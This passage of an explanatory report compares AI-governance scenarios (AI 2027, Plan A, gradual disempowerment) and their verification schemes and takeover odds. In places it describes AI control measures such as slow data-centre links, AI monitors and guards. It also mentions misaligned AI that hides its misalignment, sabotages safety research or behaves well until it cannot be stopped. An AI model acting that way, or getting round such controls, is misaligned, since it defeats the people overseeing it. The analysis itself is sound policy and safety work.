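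Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another only moves the problem from one to another. A state could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what they read. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would make them richer still.

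Kulveit and colleagues consider several remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more wealth people must give up to follow a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt such rules alone will fall behind those that don't. In a short story that a reader posted under *Catastrophe through Chaos*, one country bans automation to save jobs. The jobs don't come back, because research companies leave and automated foreign competitors take the country's markets.

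Governments may also fail to notice the problem in time. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) blames "policy myopia", the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, structural dangers. AI systems that select what people see would amplify whatever attracts attention, so governments would devote their money and expertise to one emergency after another. Experts in long-term planning would leave or move to crisis work. Human deliberation would look slow and expensive, so officials would delegate more decisions to AI. Eventually too few people would have the skill or standing to challenge those decisions, or to update the values that earlier officials had built into the systems.

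Sahoo simulates this process and finds that institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures deserve little weight because they come from equations written to represent the theory, not from measurements of real governments. The mechanism is still plausible, and it could make coordination harder because governments in the scenario studies usually reach agreements after a frightening accident, which erosion might never cause.

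### Where coordination could have helped

The table compares the three chains of events. The entries in its last two rows are inferences from the stories, since none of the works sets them out in this form.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *Catastrophe through Chaos* | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A committee votes to keep racing despite signs of misalignment | Several dangers grow at once and one gets out of hand | AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in most roles |
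| Speed | Under three and a half years from the vote to extinction | Six months to three years from transformative AI to superintelligence | Gradual, with no fixed timetable |
| Is the AI misaligned? | Yes, and it hides this | Perhaps, but four of the five dangers don't require it | Not necessarily, since each system may do what its users ask |
| Coordination that might break the chain | A verified pause between the United States and China | An agreement among companies and states to approach superintelligence more slowly | Matching rules in many countries that preserve human influence |
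| Last good opportunity | Before Agent-4 designs its successor | Before the dangers intensify together | While states and companies still need people |

All three disasters involve a lack of coordination, but that doesn't prove coordination would have prevented them, because writers who already see competition as the main danger tend to make it the cause. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of the AI even though the two governments fail to agree in December 2027. In the race ending, almost everyone dies despite a deal between the governments.

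A pause would have changed the race ending only if the United States and China had agreed within weeks and kept their word, and researchers had used the time to expose and replace Agent-4. The slowdown ending suggests that researchers could have done this, but there the United States does it in a few months without China's help. Agreement would be decisive if alignment took longer than one country dared to wait alone, and the pause would then have to last for years.

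In Hobbhahn's story, governments may fail to negotiate a good agreement for the same reasons they handle AI badly, which are too little time and too little expertise. Even with a finished treaty, they might be unable to enforce it. Some remedies don't require a foreign partner. For example, a government could decide in advance who would take over an AI company in an emergency.

People might also resist without a treaty. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also interpret events, organise and fight back, and he thinks this could redirect or reverse the slide. The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain why an automated security force could defeat it, and that explanation doesn't apply to the early years, when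 governments still rely on human police. In *AI 2027*, public anger helps to produce the vote to slow down, but the same anger precedes the opposite vote in the race ending, so resistance doesn't guarantee a slowdown. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before it arrives, which would end the gradual slide but could create other dangers.

### Could erosion continue under a treaty?

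If the United States and China verifiably agreed not to build superintelligence, they would prevent the race in *AI 2027* and give Hobbhahn's institutions more time. But companies in both countries would still replace workers with whatever AI the treaty allowed, because their domestic competitors were doing so. Consumers would still choose AI services, and politicians would still ask AI for advice.

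Many proposals for slowing AI deliberately avoid slowing the spread of existing systems. The American think tank IFP, for example, favours policies that address the risks of automated AI research while restricting wider use as little as possible, because it sees great value in that use. This approach makes sense for dangers that come from the most advanced systems, but it doesn't address erosion, which comes from wide use itself.

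Limits on growth might not stop it either. Plan A limits the growth of robots and compute to fourfold a year. If machines started out doing one hundredth as much work as people and their output grew at that rate, they would be doing as much as people in a little over three years.

A stricter treaty could do more if it kept AI well below the level where it outperforms people in almost every role. Employers and governments would then still need people, who would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental progress is enough to cause disempowerment, but their argument requires AI to eventually reach that level. Even a looser treaty would remove one cause of disempowerment, since states would have less reason to automate their armies and administrations out of fear of each other. It would have much less effect on competition between companies within a country.

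An agreement to limit the erosion of human influence would be harder to check than one on superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a minister who signs an AI's recommendation has thought about it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still produce, and how complex new laws have become. Governments could write such measures into a treaty, but enforcing it might give them enough new power to make capture more likely. They would also have to decide how much lost influence is too much, and Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which the loss becomes critical as an open research question.

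## What would a coordinated transition require?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which the United States and China do agree in time. It describes, year by year, how the world might put off superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. They predict that if governments did, the effects they describe would follow.

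They have revised the text and its figures several times since then. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the version online on 4 October 2026. The guide is second-hand, and Hamamoto wrote it with AI's help, but it details the plan's steps and numbers.

### From the first deal to the handover

In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election. By 2029 AI companies are about a year away from fully automating their own research. The American president proposes an international agreement, and China accepts. Its leaders already worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

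Neither government knows exactly how much computing power the other has, so they begin by counting it. The owners of large data centres, and suppliers such as chip factories, publicly declare their major purchases and sales. Analysts from many countries compare the declarations, and inspectors visit the sites. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

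Counting takes months, and a company could start a dangerous training run in the meantime, so the two countries pause all new training. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each side fits devices to the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new ones. A total ban is crude, but it is easier to check than a rule about which kinds of training are safe, and it gives engineers time to build better tools. Most other countries join by the end of 2029, and the members call themselves the Consortium. Kokotajlo explains in a podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that each country regulates its own companies while the others check, without a world regulator.

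Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. One is to slow down whenever safety requires it. Without this rule, AI would go from automating research to superintelligence in about a year, too fast for people to find out whether it was safe. Kokotajlo argues that developers can't rely on fixing faults as they appear, because a capable misaligned system might behave well until nobody could stop it. He expects developers to need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design.

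Another principle is total research transparency. Companies would keep the data centres that serve customers separate from those that train models, so that customers' conversations stay private while the companies publish logs of everything that happens in the training centres. Outsiders could then spot dangerous methods early and check that no executive or official has given an AI a hidden loyalty, which could be used to seize power covertly.

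Together, these two principles largely bring about the third, broad diffusion. If the leaders go slowly and publish their methods, dozens of companies in many countries catch up, and no small group controls the only powerful AI.

The last principle is reversibility. Compute keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the racers might have ten or a hundred times as much as before and would reach superintelligence sooner. The Consortium therefore arranges for the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. It also tries to get most progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has spread.

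AI improves under these rules until 2035, when it matches top human experts in every field. The Consortium then pauses again, because its safety measures would not contain a much smarter AI. Those measures mostly rely on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors.

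The purpose of the pause is to solve alignment. Researchers first use the confined systems to build honest, cooperative AIs, then set vast numbers of those AIs to work on designs that people can understand or even prove safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this in a decade on their own, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years. The difficult part is building the first trustworthy ones, because a misaligned system could sabotage the research, as the safety team in *AI 2027* suspects Agent-4 of doing. If the work fails, the pause can continue.

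By 2040 it has succeeded, and people start to hand power to AI. In Alexander's scenario, elected and other human leaders still set everyday policy, but aligned AI has the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that it could block a coup or a pointless war. This addresses the danger that people will eventually break the deal. But AI also comes to run so many institutions that humans could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to, so a mistake about alignment in 2040 would be permanent.

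### How could rivals check each other?

Software can cross a border in seconds, so the plan's checks concentrate on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, explains that frontier AI needs a great deal of computing power, so governments can monitor and limit AI by controlling where the hardware goes or how it works.

The hardware also comes from very few places. A handful of companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and a handful of factories make them. The most advanced factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company. Chips in use are hard to hide, because a large data centre is visible from space and needs its own conspicuous power supply.

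In Plan A, governments trace the chips already sold through purchase records. They start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip. Within a year they account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Records don't show where about 1 percent of the compute sold ended up, mostly because smugglers kept no list of customers and owners scrapped old chips. Investigators find half of that in data centres identified from satellite images. To trace the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

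*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could begin counting them straight away, but only if the host country let them in. Chips could instead prove their location remotely, which would be less intrusive but require more advanced technology.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. One way to check its work is recomputation, in which a checker reruns a sample of the work a data centre claims to have done and compares the results. A company that had secretly trained a model would have to explain the missing computing time or invent work that passed the check. Amodo is testing such a system on one rack of Nvidia chips, with devices that record network traffic, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid, a startup, is running trials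 in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

These trials are tiny compared with the data centres the technology would have to monitor. Alexander thinks suitable technology would take one or two years to develop, which is why the plan starts with a simple ban on training. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. The estimates in Kokotajlo's interview are less than \$10 billion for the initial hardware and an ongoing cost of 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre.

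Some conduct would remain outside the agreement's control. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is optimistic about large-scale computing but expects detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons, to be very difficult politically. No army wants foreign inspectors examining the software in its drones. Plan A mostly avoids this problem by regulating how companies train AI, so two members could comply with the agreement and still build automated armies with the models it allows.

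Judgements about safety would also cause disputes. One reader of the plan imagined an Indian company that publishes a method for making its AI more pleasant to use. In this scenario, some academics suspect that the AI has become smarter too, but standard tests don't show it, and the Indian regulator is known to be lenient. Inspectors could confirm that the company had used the published method, but they couldn't determine whether the method broke the rules.

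Ordinary computers leave another gap, because a cheat might assemble many home graphics cards, and fast economic growth would make them easier to buy unnoticed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production were heading for about twice its current level, the plan would be to limit sales with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both.

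### Why a deal would have a time limit

How much compute might escape is uncertain. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from one of the plan's supplements for a case where China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. With 80 percent confidence, China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. *Additional research for Plan A* itself acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

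A small hidden share of compute would be dangerous only if its owner had enough time to use it. The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff goes about five times faster with every tenfold increase in compute. If the same rule holds for decreases, a project with 1.5 percent of the compute would go about 19 times slower, so a one-year takeoff would take about 19 years. This roughly matches the team's estimate, as Alexander reports it, that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

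Better algorithms would shorten the 19 years. If they made each hidden chip ten times as productive, and this helped as much as having ten times as many chips, the time would fall to about four years. Chips also improve, and a model that needs a vast data centre to train today may eventually be trained on a university's computers. Governments would then have to monitor so many machines that two countries couldn't be sure of each other's compliance without very intrusive policing.

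Politics also limits how long the transition can take. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse, and points to arms control treaties that lapsed. He also argues that a very long delay would leave people exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. Plan A therefore aims to finish the most dangerous work within about ten years, while inspectors can still find most of the hardware.

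### Mutually assured compute destruction

Reversibility requires a way to destroy compute without starting a war. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Each country's chips could also contain a switch that shuts them down unless the rival country keeps sending an encrypted signal.

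One objection to MAIM, a similar threat of sabotage, was that neither power could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Putting the data centres in exposed places removes much of that difficulty, and an attack would destroy machines but might spare cities.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that this part would work. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and again by 2040. Under the five-times rule, a takeoff lasting a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors might take longer than that to confirm cheating. The cheater might also copy its best models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres.

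A more serious problem is that the threat works only if each side is willing to strike and accept the same loss in return, whereas nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side is afraid to strike. Suppose the United States secretly starts racing and China finds out. China's leaders value the result of a race at 60 if humans keep control of AI and 0 if they don't, and they value life without the new data centres at 40. They should carry out the threat only if they think the chance of losing control is above one third. A new leader who thinks the chance is 30 percent would let the race go on, and American leaders who expected this would not be deterred.

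Abundance makes the threat harder to carry out. Robots could quickly rebuild chip factories and data centres, so the victim would also have to destroy the robots and other factories, which could make up most of the economy by the late 2030s. Greater wealth therefore strengthens the case for the deal but also increases the losses from enforcing it. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

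Forethought's preferred alternative is to freeze chip production and improve AI slowly through software. This would leave less compute for anyone who cheats, and governments could allow more chips later, whereas scrapping factories they had already built would be very hard. The drawbacks are that software leaks easily to secret projects and that smaller, cleverer models may reason in ways people can't read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but argues for trying software first because that choice is easier to reverse, in line with the plan's fourth principle.

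### Growth, work and the citizen's dividend

Plan A would slow the development of superintelligence, but the economy would still grow faster than any in history. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the 2032 chapter, real output grows about 50 percent in one year. AI and robots do about 20 percent of all work by economic value that year, and about 85 percent by 2035.

In the scenario, most people then lose their jobs, and the American government supports them with a "citizen's dividend". Companies pay for permits to own compute and robots, and the government shares most of the money equally among American adults. Published accounts give different figures.

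| Measure | Accounts from July 2026 | Version of 4 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | About 85% by 2032–33 | About 50% in 2032 |
| First dividend, per person | \$25,000 in 2033 | \$45,000 in 2032 |
| Dividend in 2035, per person | \$1.6 million | About \$1 million |
| Share of people with a job | 8% in 2036–37 | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |

In the July column, the dividends come from Alexander, and the growth and employment figures come from Kokotajlo's interview. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans \$1 Million Each?* gave \$1 million for 2035 within days of the launch, so Alexander may have been using an earlier draft. The employment figures are the share of the population with jobs, which is 62 percent in the scenario's 2027. A figure of 52 percent is therefore a fall of ten percentage points, not a sign that half of all workers are unemployed.

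The October version states the dividends in 2025 dollars, but a million dollars would not buy the same things it buys now. Manufactured goods and most services would be extremely cheap, and land would be more expensive.

Dividends for people outside the United States average \$1,200 in 2032 and \$9,000 in 2035. Americans get about 38 times as much in 2032 and about 111 times as much in 2035. The AI Futures Project calls this gap "a concession to political reality" and doesn't defend it as fair. The United States would get 35 percent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 percent and all other countries 45 percent, with most of that 45 percent going to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories.

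Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who strongly suspects that 50 percent growth in a single year is "science fantasy". Pethokoukis considers even 50 percent over five years, or about 8 percent a year, extraordinary for a rich country. He also questions whether the public would accept a fall in the employment rate to 12 percent, the figure he took from the scenario in July.

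The AI Futures Project concedes that its numbers are uncertain and says it is confident only in the broad picture, in which AI transforms the economy and governments can build up enormous public funds. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3 percent a year, but few of them have studied what AGI would do. This lack of research explains why the question is open, but it is not evidence for 50 percent growth.

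Much of the plan would still work if growth were slower. Inspectors could still count chips, and the case for a slowdown depends on how dangerous AI is, not on how rich it makes people. The threat to destroy data centres would be more believable if the economy relied on them less. The dividend is the part most at risk. If AI replaced workers quickly but raised total output only modestly, millions of people would need support and there would be far less money to provide it.

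### Would it be better to stop?

The AI Futures Project's stricter option is Plan S, an indefinite halt. Governments ban training more capable models and researching better algorithms, but existing models keep running. Data centres switch from training AI to serving customers, which roughly doubles the amount of AI available to the public. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99 percent of AI compute and every advanced chip factory. Research on more powerful AI becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress falls to a tenth of its former pace or less.

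Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, the next 20 years would bring changes as large as those the internet brought, because people have barely explored what current models can do.

The team members think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they still prefer Plan A because they expect the halt under Plan S to collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would make less progress on alignment during a halt if they could study only today's systems, so the race that followed its collapse would begin with less advanced safety research than under Plan A. A halt would also help cheaters. Under Plan A, secret projects fall behind legal ones that have far more compute, but under a halt, a secret project that kept improving would eventually have the best AI in the world.

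The choice between Plan A and a halt depends largely on how long a deal can last and how hard alignment is. If a deal has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. Plan A looks better if ten years of work with expert-level AI would be enough to solve alignment. If alignment takes several decades however much AI helps, Plan A will either run out of time or tempt governments to hand over power too early. A halt might last longer, because it doesn't build up the compute that makes cheating so rewarding. It is also simpler, so regulators who don't fully understand AI would be less likely to get it wrong.

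Others have made a halt their main proposal. A draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), would restrict development until someone can build superintelligence safely, which some advocates of a halt think could take decades. The draft's supporters acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the current race does. They accept these drawbacks because they expect racing to be worse.

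Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier than Plan A. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and in favour of powerful tools that stay under human control. He would enforce this with legal liability and with limits on the compute used to train and run AI. Plan A's 2035 systems, which can do almost any expert's job, are what he wants to prevent. His proposal therefore does more to address erosion, but it would give up much of the abundance in Plan A.

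Some readers of Plan A have suggested making a halt last by destroying the machines that make advanced chips and dispersing the people who know how to build them. This would be easier to check than a ban on research, but hard to undo if it proved a mistake. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that an ineffective pause can also do harm, by using up a leader's head start and the public's patience while compute continues to grow.

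### Publishing research without helping cheats

Total transparency would give every secret project the newest methods. It also seems to conflict with the usual security advice to keep valuable research away from spies. Governments couldn't take research back once it was published. Critics add that openness has often sped up AI development. For example, Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it.

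Under Plan A, trained models remain under guard, and companies don't have to publish them. The Consortium also favours algorithms that only work well on enormous computers, so that a hidden project gains little from reading about them. It can forbid companies to use a method that looks dangerous. But the method would still be public, as Forethought points out, and anyone who broke the deal could immediately start using every banned method.

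Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn what is frightening and stop doing it. This benefit is greatest while everyone is going slowly, since a developer in a race might read about a danger and continue anyway. If spies steal most of the important discoveries anyway, as they do in *AI 2027*, secrecy would mainly keep those discoveries from safety researchers and the public. Publication gives away much more if companies can keep secrets for years. Whether to publish could depend on the discovery, which is an argument for publishing safety methods and training records first and delaying the most powerful algorithms.

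### Would both governments accept?

Alexander says the team assumed the United States would act unusually wisely but tried to make China's behavior believable. The plan's compute figures support his argument that China would gain from an enforced tie. Before the deal, the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's compute and China holds 8 percent. By 2040 in the plan, the United States holds 35 percent and China holds 20 percent, and China also has access to every published American method.

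China might still refuse the deal, because it would have to put its new data centres in Canada, an American ally, and trust the next US president to keep the bargain. Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was far off would see little reason to take these risks or let in inspectors. In the story, they become worried enough to agree in time, but it gives no evidence of how likely that is.

The terms that make it plausible that China would agree also make the United States harder to persuade. Forethought worries that if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed any compute, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today. Destroying compute would restore America's lead to about ten to one, but China would keep what it had learned. In one of the plan's less hopeful scenarios, talks fail because the United States won't allow Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

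The AI Futures Project has since looked for a first step that doesn't depend on China. Its August 2026 paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite other countries to join. It could temporarily pause improvements to frontier AI, or require companies to spend perhaps 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they share openly. Other options are to let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, or to have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk.

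A country that slows down alone normally lets its rival catch up. One argument is that the United States would lose less of its lead over China than this suggests, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. This argument gets weaker the more China can discover for itself, and American regulators may not learn how much it can discover until American development has already slowed.

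## How much does coordination change the odds of a good future?

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much better an agreement with China would be than anything the United States could do alone. Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's six authors, made these rough guesses in a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*, and Hamamoto reports them. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact values, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the plans without an agreement.

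### Four plans without an agreement

The comparison assumes that the United States starts attempting one of the plans in early 2029. Under Plan A, it makes a verified deal with China to slow down, and companies publish almost all of their AI research.

Plan D is a race in which developers automate AI research at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. In the accompanying story, AI takes over coding in early 2030, and research on AI software speeds up to five times its present pace. By late 2030 this research is at least 250 times as fast, and superintelligence arrives in early 2031.

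Under Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, slowing down for at least a month without any new regulation. In the story, talks with China fail over inspections, and the leading company reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can devote 20 percent of their compute to safety and still outpace China.

Plan C+ adds regulation. The government slows American companies by at least two months and may use export controls to hold China back, but it doesn't sabotage Chinese projects.

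Under Plan B, the United States attacks China's AI programme to widen its lead, then spends the extra time on safety. One version uses only cyberattacks and pressure on supply chains, and another includes physical attacks. In the story, the president controls a single merged American project, and by 2031 has to choose between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future if there is no takeover | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
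|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 (physical) | 50% | 25% | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% | 8–25% |
| C: leader spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25–50% |

Takeoff in this table starts with AI that can automate coding and ends with AI that could take over the world. The takeoff lengths and the two outcome probabilities are Lifland's median estimates across different ways of carrying out each plan. The fifth column, which is not from Lifland, divides the chance of a great future by the chance of avoiding takeover. The final column gives the range of answers from five of the authors. Hamamoto's table has no outcome estimates for Plan S, the indefinite halt, so it doesn't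 show whether a halt would be better than Plan A.

### What the agreement itself adds

On these figures, a great future is about four times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, an increase of 32 percentage points. But much of that increase doesn't require rivals to coordinate. Domestic regulation under Plan C+ would raise the chance from 10 to 25 percent, and an agreement with China would then raise it to 42 percent. Those last 17 points are a better estimate of what coordination between states adds, though they include some benefit from publishing research, which one country could require on its own.

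A single company's restraint also seems to matter a great deal. Takeoff under Plan C is only about five weeks longer than under Plan D, yet the chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. The extra time alone can hardly explain that difference. A company willing to pause would probably also spend more on safety and take warnings more seriously.

Plan A gives safety researchers far more time. They put in a million person-years of work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and use 200,000 times as much compute. Lifland still gives misaligned AI a 28 percent chance of taking over under Plan A. His figures imply that a little care would prevent some disasters and that others might happen despite an enormous research effort.

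Plan B buys more time than Plan C+ but doesn't raise the chance of a great future. According to the plan, sabotage carries a high risk of war and would concentrate power. The plan also warns that a government might adopt the sabotage but skip the slowdown, which would keep all the dangers of a race and add an early conflict.

### Avoiding takeover and using the opportunity well

Hamamoto's account doesn't define a "great future". A natural assumption is that a great future requires avoiding a misaligned takeover, and the fifth column of the table depends on it. If it is right, Plan A has two advantages over Plan D: people are more likely to avoid takeover, and if they do, they are more likely to reach a great future.

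Plan A's advantage over Plan D comes more from avoiding takeover than from how well people do afterward. Plan D's chance of a great future is 10 percent. That would rise to 29 percent if Plan D matched Plan A only in how often it avoided takeover, and to 15 percent if it matched Plan A only in how well people did once takeover was avoided.

The evidence for the smaller advantage is also weak, because it rests on round numbers. If Lifland had given Plan D a 14 percent chance of a great future instead of 10, the chance of a great future once takeover was avoided would be almost the same under either plan. There is still good reason to expect some difference. The AI Futures Project argues that if a race produced aligned AI, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A tries to prevent this by letting dozens of companies catch up.

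The decomposition would fail if Lifland counted some takeovers as great futures. A misaligned AI might, for example, leave people a small share of enormous wealth and let them run their own affairs. Many people would call that comfortable, but whether they would call it great depends on how much they value human control.

Plan A also leaves a 30 percent chance that people avoid takeover but still don't get a great future, compared with 15 percent under Plan D. These outcomes could include power capture, war and erosion. They are more likely under Plan A because takeover is much less likely. A government that adopted Plan A would therefore need to worry more about what happens after alignment succeeds.

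### What a better chance of Plan A is worth

All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely path. Thomas Larsen gives it 50 percent, Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30 each, Ryan Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. They give Plan A between 3 and 15 percent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", a somewhat broader category.

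If a political campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of a great future would rise by 3.2 points, a tenth of the 32-point difference between the two plans. That is a lot for anyone who thinks the whole future is at stake. But the campaign would have to be extremely successful, since by the most pessimistic author's estimate it would raise the chance of Plan A from 3 to 13 percent.

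Other changes could do as much good. If Plan D has a 40 percent chance of happening, making it safe enough to raise its chance of a great future from 10 to 18 percent would also add 3.2 percentage points to the overall chance. So would moving about 21 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C+. Nobody has estimated which of these changes would be easiest.

The plans could also follow one another, and Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown domestic regulation coming first. Suppose the United States begins with Plan C+ and has a one in three chance of extending it into Plan A, with no loss from the later start. The chance of a great future would then be about 31 percent, compared with 25 percent if regulation never led to a deal.

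Timing is one reason for a country to limit its own AI industry without waiting for an international agreement. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate a plan starting in 2029 has about an even chance of being too late to prevent it. Breakthroughs could also happen during negotiations. He thinks Chinese leaders would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted costly limits on its own industry.

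An agreement could also start and then fail. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says Plan A would most likely fail because regulators allowed an AI they wrongly believed to be safe, probably in the early years, before they had much experience. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second. A war over Taiwan could cause one even if the war had nothing to do with AI, because each side would stop letting the other see its research.

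He expects a broken deal to leave the world no worse off than if nobody had signed it, since safety research would have advanced in the meantime. Forethought is less sure, because of the compute built up during the deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal that holds gives a 50 percent chance of a great future and one that collapses gives 5 percent, half the 10 percent chance under Plan D. The deal is then better than racing if it has more than an 11 percent chance of holding, but it needs more than a 44 percent chance to be better than domestic regulation alone. A fragile agreement could therefore be clearly better than racing but worse than domestic regulation.

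### Why the authors disagree

Lifland's colleagues agree much more about Plan A than about Plan D. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70 to 81 percent under Plan A, but from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt) under Plan D. These estimates rest on somewhat looser assumptions than the figures in Lifland's comparison, but that can't explain such a large contrast.

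How much coordination helps depends partly on how much time alignment needs. In some possible worlds, a year of hurried work is enough. In others, developers need several years of careful work, and in the rest even Plan A fails. If Plan A succeeds wherever Plan D does, the estimates imply the following chances for these three cases.

| How hard alignment is | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
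| Easy enough to succeed even in a race | 25% | 10% | 55% |
| Succeeds under Plan A but not in a race | 47% | 60–71% | 15–26% |
| Fails even under Plan A | 28% | 19–30% | 19–30% |

The middle row shows the benefit of Plan A over a race, which is at least 60 points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt. They give similar chances that alignment is too hard for Plan A, so nearly all of their disagreement is about whether a rushed effort would be enough. This is a simplification, since success also depends on how carefully companies behave, but time is central to Kokotajlo's argument. He compares a safe AI to a safe car, which has to cost more than a car without seat belts or airbags. A safe AI would likewise need more resources, including time, and he doubts that anyone could align superintelligence at full speed.

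The same disagreement appears over Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of takeover at about 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20. Lifland's estimate here is ten points more optimistic than the one in his comparison, perhaps because the two descriptions of Plan C differ. This ten-point difference is as large as the gap between Plans B and C in his comparison, so the order of the plans in the middle of the table deserves little weight.

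*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes responses from several people outside the team whose views are more extreme than Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a halt, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and ignore advice to stop. If he is right, Plan A by itself would rarely prevent a takeover. He thinks its main benefit would be producing evidence that might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, in which case there would be much less danger to prevent. Slowing down looks most beneficial to people whose views lie between these two.

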